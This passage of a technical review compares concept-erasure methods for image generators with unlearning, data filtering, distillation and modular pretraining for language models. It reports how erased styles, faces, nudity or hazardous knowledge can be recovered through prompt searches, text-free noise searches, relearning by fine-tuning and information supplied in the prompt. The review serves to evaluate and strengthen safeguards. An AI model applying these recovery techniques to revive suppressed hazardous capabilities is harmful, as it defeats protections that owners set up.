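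The guidance formula suggests that it is. Suppose that training reaches its target exactly and that nothing spreads from one prediction to the other. At γ = 7.5, generation under the prompt then uses the following combinations:

| Training | Guided prediction under the prompt |
|---|---|
| Source prompt only | 7.5 · target − 6.5 · ε(sₜ, ∅) |
| Empty prompt only | 7.5 · ε(sₜ, c) − 6.5 · target |
| Both prompts | target |

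With training only under the empty prompt, guidance would push the picture away from the realistic counterpart and towards Van Gogh, which is the danger described earlier for edits that change only the empty-prompt prediction. With both, the two predictions agree, so the strength of the guidance no longer matters. The ablation does not include how often the version trained only under the empty prompt still drew a Van Gogh when asked for one, or the results of text-based recovery tests for any of the partial versions.

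Adding the empty prompt to the training worsened the FID from 16.0 to 22.0, probably because every guided image uses the empty-prompt prediction. An unintended change to that prediction therefore affects even pictures that have nothing to do with Van Gogh. The retention loss removed most of this damage without bringing the style back in the text-free test.

### Which layers have to change

With the full loss in place, Xiang and colleagues also varied which parts of the U-Net the training could edit. The prompt search in this table was the strongest text-based test on the unedited model:

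| Layers edited | Weights edited | Prompt search | Text-free test | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and value matrices of cross-attention | 19 million | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All of cross-attention | 44 million | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 50 million | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention layers | 94 million | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815 million | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
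| All linear and convolutional layers | 859 million | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

The key and value matrices take only the text as input. Under the empty prompt, that input is the same for every picture, so the matrices can do little to distinguish a half-formed Van Gogh from a half-formed photograph. UCE and RECE edit these matrices. The 46 per cent in the first row suggests that such methods would do badly on the text-free test even with a better training objective.

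The rest of cross-attention does process the image, which probably explains why editing all of it reduced the rate to 2 per cent. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the edit needs both kinds of attention, but the last five rows differ by three pictures at most. The FID is a better reason to include self-attention.

Erasing nudity required training different weights. Editing the attention layers left a text-free recovery rate of 6.8 per cent, perhaps because nudity varies more from picture to picture than one painter's style. Xiang and colleagues then trained only the tenth of the weights outside cross-attention with the largest gradients, and the rate fell to 0 at the same FID of 15.5. Both versions trained for 5,000 steps, against 1,000 for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. An owner who wanted to erase a new concept would probably have to experiment with the choice of layers again.

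### Comparison with earlier edits

The next table gives recovery rates in per cent. The second column shows the most successful of six text-based tests.

| Model | Van Gogh, best text-based test | Van Gogh, text-free | Taylor Swift, text-free | Nudity, text-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96 | 76 | 100 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 32 | 60 | 96 | 39.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 44 | 68 | not tested | 44.9 |
| STEREO | 4 | 46 | 94 | 47.5 |
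| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO train against prompts or embeddings that revive the concept, but this protects them much less when the test uses no text. That test recovers Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn in 68 per cent of cases, close to the 76 per cent it recovers from the unedited model. SalUn, which retrains the weights that matter most for the concept, is a more extreme case. After it erased nudity, six text-based tests never recovered the concept, but the test without text did so in 47.5 per cent of cases, although the edit had worsened the FID from 14.0 to 31.1.

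The older methods give similar results on other concepts. Xiang and colleagues report that the text-free test recovered four kinds of object at average rates between 75 and 90 per cent across eight edits. After STEREO, the recovery rate was 94 per cent for Taylor Swift, but 46 per cent for Elon Musk and 64 per cent for Adam Lambert. The test also worked on PixArt, a model that uses a Transformer instead of a U-Net. After an ESD edit to that model, ordinary prompts never produced a parachute, but the text-free test produced one in 42 of 50 cases.

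These numbers are evidence only if the test can fail. An earlier version of the test "recovered" Van Gogh's style from a network with random weights in 60 per cent of cases and Taylor Swift in 88 per cent. The revised version, which produced all the results above, scored 0 for both. A random network is an easy control, though, because it can't denoise anything. VisualErase is a more demanding control because its network still generates ordinary pictures well. The test fails on it nearly every time, so the test does not simply extract any picture from any working model. The high rates for STEREO and AdvUnlearn are therefore stronger evidence that something remained in those networks.

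The 6 per cent for Taylor Swift is three pictures out of 50. The detector errors that Xiang and colleagues identified came from the prompt searches, so they do not explain these three. STEREO did slightly better than VisualErase against prompts for Swift. Its rate was zero, whereas the best search against VisualErase scored 8 per cent before the correction for detector errors.

The results for nudity depend more on the judge. The text-free rate for VisualErase is 0 under the strict rule used by Xiang and colleagues, but 19.5 per cent with a standard detector. The strict rule requires recognisable anatomy and counts heavy blur as successful erasure, which matters because the edited model sometimes produces a patch of blur by itself. On 83 labelled images, the rule raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 positive cases. VisualErase comes first under either judge, and every other edit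 scored at least 73.7 per cent with the standard detector. The order of the other edits changes, with SalUn tying with STEREO for the worst result under the strict rule but coming second under the standard detector.

### Redirection, retraining and other open questions

VisualErase is the strongest evidence so far that an edit can block both text-based and text-free recovery while leaving general image quality nearly intact. The evidence covers one artist, one singer and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang and colleagues also erased the tench, a kind of fish, but gave no recovery rates because the classifier kept mistaking other fish and blurred objects for it. DUO has some results on Stable Diffusion 3, where the edit removed nudity without worsening the FID.

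The seven recovery tests of VisualErase are a good start, but they omit several that succeeded against other robust edits. For example, nobody has reported how VisualErase performs under classifier guidance, where the task-vector edits were weakest. The comparison also omits task vectors and DUO, so it doesn't show whether an explicit counterpart works better than subtracting weights or learning from preferences. A failed search leaves other inputs untried, so these results don't limit the risk over all inputs.

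The evidence on collateral damage is also incomplete. The FID of 14.7 comes from everyday captions, few of which have much to do with painting. The experiment with guns and cameras showed that a model can keep a normal FID and still lose a neighbouring concept. A useful check would be to prompt the edited model for Monet, or for other singers who resemble Taylor Swift.

Redirecting a style also may not remove it from the model. A model that had never seen a Van Gogh would probably still restore a lightly noised one quite well, because a good denoiser can handle unfamiliar pictures. The VisualErase network has instead learned to turn the same picture into a realistic scene, while the retention loss teaches it to leave realistic scenes unchanged. To do both, it has to detect the style, so some representation of the style may well remain after the edit.

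This would matter most if someone trained the model further. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can bring suppressed content back even when the new training data is harmless, so a user adapting a model to their own pictures could undo its safeguards by accident. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether this happens with VisualErase. For Van Gogh, their edit changes about a tenth of the U-Net's weights in 1,000 small steps, and a short period of further training might reverse it.

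## Suppressing and removing knowledge in language models

Further training has become the standard test of erasure in language models. Owners usually want to erase a body of knowledge from these models, such as hazardous virology. Most of the research is called machine unlearning, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this term covers two different goals.

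### Removal and suppression

Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model's weights. The reference method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely by changing either the trained model or the system around it.

Suppression doesn't imply removal, because an answer that a model no longer gives may still be stored in its weights. Removal doesn't imply suppression either. If an owner deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains, the new model will still have learned the format of phone numbers and may produce that one. The owner also has to decide which data to delete, which is easy for a single web page and hard for a topic. An output filter that blocks text about Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so a service with such a filter keeps some of the knowledge even if the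 model has none.

Conditional erasure is a form of suppression. Unconditional erasure is close to removal, but removal is defined by how the weights were produced, and unconditional erasure by what the model can do. A model retrained without the target data therefore counts as removal by construction, but it may still have the capability that unconditional erasure is meant to eliminate.

Output filters and methods that edit a model's activations while it runs only suppress knowledge, because they leave the weights unchanged. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that activation editing may hide an answer and leave the underlying representation intact. Refusal training changes the weights, but it teaches the model to decline. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the view that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. Unlearning is meant to remove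 the knowledge itself, but Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, because the methods do not try to guarantee that the data no longer influences the model.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) matches levels of forgetting to the adversaries they can stop. Behavioural suppression works against people who can only send ordinary prompts. Weakening the knowledge inside the model makes it harder to recover for people with partial access. "True forgetting", where the model behaves like one trained without the data, is supposed to work even against people who have the weights. That claim is too strong, because anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material, so forgetting can at most make them teach it from scratch.

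### Training on some facts and testing others

If someone trains an unlearned model on the erased facts and it then answers correctly, the training may simply have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should not be predictably different in a world where the other year was correct. In symbols,

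I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the test approximates it. The researchers unlearn 785 facts, then train the model on 628 of them and ask about the other 157. The facts can't be inferred from one another, so accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights. The test works because unlearning often teaches the model to withhold a certain kind of fact in general, and training on some of the facts makes it stop withholding the rest.

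Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, by retraining the unlearned models on some of the facts and testing them on the rest. One method raised the model's error on the facts, one trained it on wrong answers, and one, RMU, scrambled its internal activations on the topic. The model had learned the facts in pretraining, and they included dates of twentieth-century events and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. On the held-out facts, the retrained models reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's score after the same retraining.

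This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a ratio of 88 per cent would mean recovering about 80 per cent of what it knew beyond guessing. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge, the dates could still be recovered.

The result was different for facts that the researchers had recently added by fine-tuning, which were the birth years of invented people. For these facts, two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen these birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so the held-out facts were unguessable. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on freshly added facts can overstate how well unlearning works. They also acknowledge that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different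 part of the network. The test also does not suit skills such as programming, because a model that practises some tasks gets better at the others.

Unlearning methods have since improved on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran it on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the arrows run from the score after unlearning to the score after training on the other facts:

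| Held-out facts | Original model | RMU | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The best combination also did little harm to general knowledge. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam, by at most 1.3 points, while RMU lowered them by between 8 and 20.

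Xiao and colleagues explain the weakness of ordinary unlearning by the shape of the model's activations, which vary mostly along a few dominant directions. Unlearning mainly shifts the activations along those directions, and retraining easily shifts them back. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining undoes along a direction is roughly

1 − exp(−c · σ² · n)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, n the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining undoes 90 per cent of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 2 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The best combination therefore keeps the dominant directions out of the unlearning. Most of the gain comes from an earlier technique, CIR, which filters them out of the weight updates. On biology, CIR cut the score after retraining from 58.8 to 29.7 per cent, and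 the new technique lowered it to 26.4.

A score close to guessing after one programme of retraining is good evidence of removal, but other programmes might recover more. Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after a modest amount of relearning and a variant of RMU regained 30, while some models that seemed to resist relearning had merely collapsed. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that forgets very thoroughly by ordinary measures, but its forgetting still weakens when someone trains on the erased data. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the best variant stayed close to a model that had never seen the data, even after training on a tenth of it. Recovery tests on image models usually don't include a model that never saw the data as a control.

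Whether retraining restores suppressed knowledge depends heavily on the retraining data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret returned within one to three steps of training on the secret itself, but not within fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain. Deeb and Roger's test falls between these two cases because it retrains on facts that the same procedure had erased. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also concludes, from changes inside the network, that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

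### Leaving the topic out of the training data

An owner who has the resources to train a new model can keep the topic out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, and a small classifier could then check these and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

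On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

The filtered models performed much worse on the target biology but as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. They also withstood training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a harmful topic.

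Filtering whole documents can miss knowledge in small fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

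The factor of 7,000 somewhat overstates the method's effect, because filtering acts directly on the prediction of medical words. But the filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, even though recognising those questions might seem to require some medical knowledge.

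Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Filtering also requires the owner to find nearly all the relevant text before training begins.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when unlearning looks perfect from a model's outputs. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly from a little training on Korean text. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

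Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs and differ greatly in what they have kept. Lee and colleagues compared outputs only on certain kinds of text, and the models might have responded differently to an unusual prompt. But ordinary prompts could not have shown which model still had the language in its weights.

Without an oracle to copy, owners can suppress the knowledge with ordinary unlearning and then train a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model. The second step is distillation, which many developers already use to make smaller, cheaper models. The fresh network learns the suppressed behaviour from the first model's outputs and doesn't start from the weights that held the knowledge. In the experiments with logical clauses described earlier, a student network trained from random weights did well for the same reason.

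Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ(student) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · N

where N is a set of random weights and β sets their scale. At α = 0 the student is the suppressed model, and at α = 1 and β = 1 it is a completely new network. A higher α gives more resistance to relearning but requires more computation for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and only 0.01 per cent of the training data needed labels.

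Those figures come from small models trained on a language or arithmetic. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing general model, UNDO also slowed the relearning of biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by about 5 per cent, and other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training. That is plausible, but until someone tests a longer repair, the case for UNDO on general models is much weaker than the small experiments suggest.

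### Knowledge in removable weights

A third approach trains on the dangerous text but controls which weights store the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed the basic method, in which text on the topic updates only a reserved set of weights during training, and the owner deletes those weights afterwards. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the error on hazardous biology text was still up by 0.182 after retraining on virology, compared with 0.032 on general text.

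Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. Text known to be on the topic updates only the reserved weights. Text known to be harmless passes through the network with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network. They removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

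An RMU model took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model. The masked model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Masking made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights specialise in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic also tends to update them more than the rest of the network. In a bilingual model that was supposed to lose its Spanish, the remaining weights learned only about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. If a filter misses the same text, the model learns from it as it would from any other training data.

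Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each topic a small module of its own. A layer's output is

h(out) = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h(in))

where E₁ is the core module, which is always on, and each other mᵢ is 1 or 0 according to whether the owner wants topic i. One training run can therefore serve trusted users with virology and everyone else without it. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave much the same results as filtering the data. With labels for only half of the data, it worked better. The models without a topic's module predicted text on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering.

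A module that is switched off is still in the weights, and switching it back on fully restores the capability. Switching it off is therefore a safeguard only when the owner runs the model, and the owner has to delete the module before releasing the weights. Even then, knowledge that overlaps heavily with what the owner wants to keep may not separate cleanly. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens in their fine-tuning test, roughly a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so it is less certain that the modular models would resist a determined adversary.

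### New prompts, further training and supplied information

None of these three approaches comes with a proof, so their resistance to each kind of recovery has to be tested. They should resist new prompts better than refusal training does because there is less knowledge for a prompt to draw out. Filtering has the best direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted adversarially chosen prompts better on average than models with circuit breaking did, though they did worse when the prompt contained worked examples. Lee and colleagues tested recovery through further training, so the resistance of distilled models to prompts is mostly inferred from how slowly they relearn.

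Further training eventually defeats all of these methods, because a model that can learn a topic once can learn it again. But they do make the knowledge harder to recover. Someone who wants it back has to collect something like the original training text and pay for the computation, whereas a few examples may be enough to reverse ordinary unlearning.

None of the three methods protects against information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still use the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of selective gradient masking, and there is no obvious reason a distilled model would differ. This matters for any model that can search the web. To stop a model from using text in its prompt, the owner has to suppress the behaviour. Circuit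 breaking did this in O'Brien and colleagues' test and worked well together with filtering, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text at once.

### Where the analogy with images is weak

Much of the work on images turned on the empty-prompt prediction, and a language model has no such separate branch. It predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the prompt is simply the beginning of the text. For a prompt x and an answer y,

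p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

In a language model, the prompted and unprompted distributions therefore always agree, whereas an edit to a diffusion model can change one without the other. Training under the empty prompt, the step that made VisualErase work, has no direct counterpart in language models. Making an answer rare in unprompted text would offer little protection, for the same reason that an image model with low overall risk can still have high risk on rare prompts.

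Text-free tests don't carry over to language models either, because there is no starting noise to search. The test with held-out facts, however, could be adapted for image models. If an owner erased fifty singers' faces from an image model in a single edit, a tester could train the model on pictures of forty of them and see whether the other ten came back. The training pictures would not show those ten faces, which would answer the usual objection that the test itself supplied the concept.

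The other difference is that a language model can infer a fact from other facts. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records, so that its weights hold nothing about that person. When a user types in the person's address and a few other details, the model correctly infers a health condition from what it learned about many similar people. Deeb and Roger's test deliberately avoids such cases by using facts that nobody could guess, so even a perfect score on it would not show that an owner had made inferable knowledge inaccessible.

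## What an erased model should still be able to do

An obvious standard for an erased model is a model that never learned the concept. Pham and colleagues call this standard innocence. It is attractive because a model trained on everything except Van Gogh shows both what should be missing from the erased model and how well that model should still draw Monet, bananas and churches.

Pham and colleagues nevertheless argue that an innocent model may be unsafe. If it understands both "safe for work" and negation, it might produce the opposite on request. They did not test this, and the example assumes a more advanced model than Stable Diffusion 1.4. But their point doesn't depend on negation, since a model that has never seen a concept may still be able to assemble it from other things it has learned.

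### Supplying the missing piece in a prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes et al., 2024) develops this argument for language models. It separates basic facts from the concepts built out of them. For example, a cat is an animal with certain kinds of ears, eyes and tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops.

Suppose a model's owner removes "tiger" perfectly. A user can still write in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then answer questions about tigers. Removing any of the five features that define a tiger would destroy a concept the owner wants to keep, because cats need the ears, eyes and tail, and zebras need the size and stripes.

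Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a question about the removed topic, the user looks for a context such that

M′(context + x) ≈ M(x)

Removing more knowledge during unlearning can't prevent this, because the argument also applies to a model that never saw the topic. By this argument, an owner who wants to keep a model from using some knowledge also has to filter its inputs and outputs.

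*UnUnlearning* is a position paper and reports no experiments. The best evidence for it comes from O'Brien and colleagues' language models, which had seen almost no dangerous biology in training but could still use a scientific abstract supplied in the prompt. The argument matters less in practice when the user has to supply more information. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but a field of expertise might take a textbook, and someone who already has the textbook gains less from the model. Models should need less information from the user as they get better at reasoning, so removal that is adequate for one model may not be for its successor.

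### Learning a style from twenty paintings

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model almost entirely on photographs and then tested how easily it could learn a painter's style. They started with a collection of camera images and removed any whose captions mentioned art or whose content CLIP flagged as art, which left 9.11 million images. They also trained the image decoder from scratch and used a text encoder trained without images, since CLIP might have brought in some visual knowledge of art.

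In a sample of 10,000 images, the filter cut the number with any kind of artwork from 315 to about 70, most of them sculptures, logos and installations. None of the remaining images showed a painting, although that is compatible with up to about 2,700 paintings in the whole collection. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

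They then picked 17 artists and trained a small add-on to the model for each, using between 9 and 50 paintings (22 on average). In a study, 42 participants saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated images matched the style better. They preferred the photograph-trained model with its add-on to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76 per cent of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the add-on was trained on a consistent selection of the artist's work. A better control is Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of add-on. With add-ons on both, the two models did about equally well at a related task, restyling existing images. Training on millions of artworks apparently gave little advantage once about twenty paintings by the artist were available.

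An image model trained on almost no paintings can therefore still learn to imitate a particular painter after a short training run. Ren and colleagues likewise conclude that artists' styles may remain easy to copy even if developers train only on art they have permission to use.

A weaker user, who can supply a picture but can't change the weights, would probably get much less of an artist's style from the photograph-trained model. StyleAligned carries a style over to new images during generation, without training the model. On a measure of similarity to the artist's real works, it scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 with the photograph-trained model, compared with 0.34 for the add-on.

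A model like this could also serve as the control that fine-tuning recovery tests usually lack, because it shows how quickly a model learns a style it has never seen.

### Absolute safety

A stricter aim, which Pham and colleagues call absolute safety, is to make unwanted output impossible. They object that this depends on recognising every unsafe output. Their other criteria take the set of unsafe outputs, U, as given, which is reasonable for a single style or face. Defining U for "anything unsafe" would require describing every harmful thing a model might produce, including those nobody has thought of yet. They leave that problem to future research.

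Even a complete list of forbidden images might not be enough, because whether an image is harmful can depend on how it is used. The same picture of a politician may be satire on one website and part of a fraud on another.

Absolute safety also doesn't specify what the model should keep. As Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues point out in *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), a model that produces only black images would score perfectly on erasure. A useful definition of success has to limit both what the model may produce and what the edit changes.

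### The smallest change that removes a concept

George, Murata and colleagues (2026) build that limit into their definition in *TILDE*. Their ideal is a model retrained without the concept. To approximate this with less compute, they look for the distribution of images closest to the original model's among those that show little enough of the concept.

Write p(x | c) for the original model's probability of image x under prompt c, and p′(x | c) for the edited model's. E(x) is a penalty that is zero for images without the concept and grows as the concept becomes clearer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the edited distribution has moved:

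KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(x | c) · log[p′(x | c) / p(x | c)]

George and colleagues minimise this divergence, averaged over prompts, while keeping the average penalty at or below a limit δ. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add β times the penalty to the divergence and minimise the sum. Setting the derivative to zero for each image gives log[p′(x | c) / p(x | c)] = −β · E(x) + a constant, and therefore

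p′(x | c) = p(x | c) · exp(−β · E(x)) / Z(c)

where Z(c) makes the probabilities under each prompt add up to one. Images without the concept keep their relative proportions, so the edit doesn't have to name an anchor. ESD's aim has the same form. Its penalty is the logarithm of how clearly an image shows the concept, but it applies to images in general, whereas TILDE's target applies separately under every prompt.

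The formula can have less effect than it seems to promise. Suppose β is 1 and 99 per cent of a prompt's images show the concept with a penalty of 5, while the other 1 per cent carry no penalty. Reweighting multiplies the odds of the concept by exp(−5), or about 1/148:

share of the concept = 0.99 · e⁻⁵ / (0.99 · e⁻⁵ + 0.01) ≈ 40%

For a prompt that produces the concept in only 1 per cent of images, the same penalty reduces the share to about 0.007 per cent. The reweighting is therefore least effective for the prompts that produce the concept most reliably, such as its name. Reducing the share from 99 to 1 per cent would take a penalty of about 9.2.

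If all of a prompt's images carry the same penalty, Z(c) cancels it and the prompt's output doesn't change. For example, if a prompt yields only Van Goghs, all equally penalised, the edited model that differs least from the original still produces Van Goghs. In practice, penalties vary between images, so the edited model would favour those that show the concept least clearly.

The limit δ does not rule this out, because it applies to an average over prompts. A prompt that makes up 0.1 per cent of the traffic and always produces the concept with a penalty of 5 adds only 0.005 to the average, so it would fit under a limit of 0.01. In Pham and colleagues' terms, the constraint is a form of marginal safety.

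The target also differs from a model that was never trained on Van Gogh's paintings, which would have to extrapolate a meaning for his name. The reweighted model still associates the name with a painter, and it samples from the other images that the original model associated with the name.

### How well the target works in practice

George and colleagues train a model towards this target using a penalty based on an image's CLIP similarity to short descriptions of the concept. The penalty is zero below a similarity of 0.22 and rises exponentially above it. The training method comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce outputs with probability proportional to a given weight instead of searching for the single best one. Training changes only a small add-on to the attention layers.

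The main results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each concept, a vision-language model judged images generated from 20 prompts not used in training. "Forgotten" is the percentage of images without the erased concept, and "related kept" is the accuracy on similar concepts that the model should have kept. Concept Ablation trains the model to replace the erased concept with an anchor concept, and MACE erases many concepts at once.

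| Method | Objects: forgotten | Objects: related kept | Styles: forgotten | Styles: related kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77 | 58 | 70 | 71 |
| UCE | 62 | 87 | 29 | 93 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 | 91 | 86 | 72 |
| DUO | 91 | 76 | 56 | 49 |
| MACE | 44 | 79 | 100 | 3 |
| TILDE | 97 | 72 | 88 | 76 |

TILDE is a good compromise for objects, although DUO keeps slightly more of the related objects. For styles, TILDE beats Concept Ablation by two points on forgetting and four on related styles, but these averages cover only three styles, so the two methods are probably about equally good.

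The design matters more than these small differences. When George and colleagues erased Pikachu without the threshold, every image received some penalty, and accuracy on related characters fell to 8 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the full method. Rewarding the model only for avoiding Pikachu removed the character almost completely, but accuracy on general prompts was just 33 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the full method. This supports their view that an edit should specify the whole target distribution.

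They also tried to measure closeness to a retrained model directly, with a score called FADE:

FADE = average of log(p_retrained / p_edited) over the retrained model's images + average of log(p_edited / p_retrained) over the edited model's images

A score of zero would mean that the two models are identical. For styles, TILDE scored 130 and UCE 138, although UCE forgot the styles only 29 per cent of the time. Scissorhands scored 150, although it had ruined the images (its FID was 171). The score is not yet a reliable test of innocence, because it puts these three models so close together.

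TILDE has the same gap between aim and training as ESD. Its target covers every prompt, but the basic version trains on 30 prompts written to show the concept. The percentages in the table come from ordinary requests, not recovery tests.

### What the benchmarks find

Published comparisons of collateral damage used to rely on a few unrelated concepts and the FID. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined seven methods and 33 concepts in much more detail, including celebrities, artists and cartoon characters. For each erased concept, it took the 100 dictionary words closest to that concept by CLIP similarity and checked whether the edited model could still draw them.

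| Method | Images still showing the erased concept | Nearby words still drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65% | 59% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 25% | 54% | 13.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 30% | 53% | 14.2 |
| MACE | 15% | 31% | 15.3 |
| ESD | 14% | 26% | 14.5 |
| Receler | 9% | 32% | 15.2 |

ESD loses more than half of the nearby words, while its FID rises by only 1.3. For example, the unedited model drew a banana in eight of ten images, but after Pikachu was erased, the ESD model did so in two and the Receler model in one. MACE often drew the banana in the wrong colour. Moon and colleagues suggest that such edits affect whatever is close to the erased concept in CLIP's space, and bananas are yellow, like Pikachu.

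No method came first on every measure. UCE had the best average rank, but it came sixth of seven at removing the concept. A ranking that counts many kinds of preservation and only a few kinds of removal tends to favour the edit that changes the model least.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested a different ability, which is combining things correctly. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had removed nudity, and prompted them for harmless scenes such as a green banana and a brown dog. The table gives a selection of their results:

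| Method | Images without nudity | Change in composition score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | | 17.9 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | 18.3 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −3% | 18.5 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −11% | 18.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −37% | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48% | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | 73.1 |

AdvUnlearn again shows how much damage the FID can miss. Its images look about as realistic as before, and on a second benchmark it drew single objects as well as the unedited model did. But it drew two requested objects together only 20 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent before the edit. It also became much worse at following prompts close to the erased concept. When the researchers removed the nudity from the test prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", AdvUnlearn's score for following them was 65 per cent lower than the unedited model's.

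Four of the six methods that removed all nudity lost more than a third of their composition score, but ResAlign-u lost hardly anything, and ACE came within half a point of complete removal with no loss in composition. The trade-off between erasure and composition is therefore less consistent than Komaei Koma and colleagues describe, as they partly acknowledge when they call the damage neither uniform nor inevitable.

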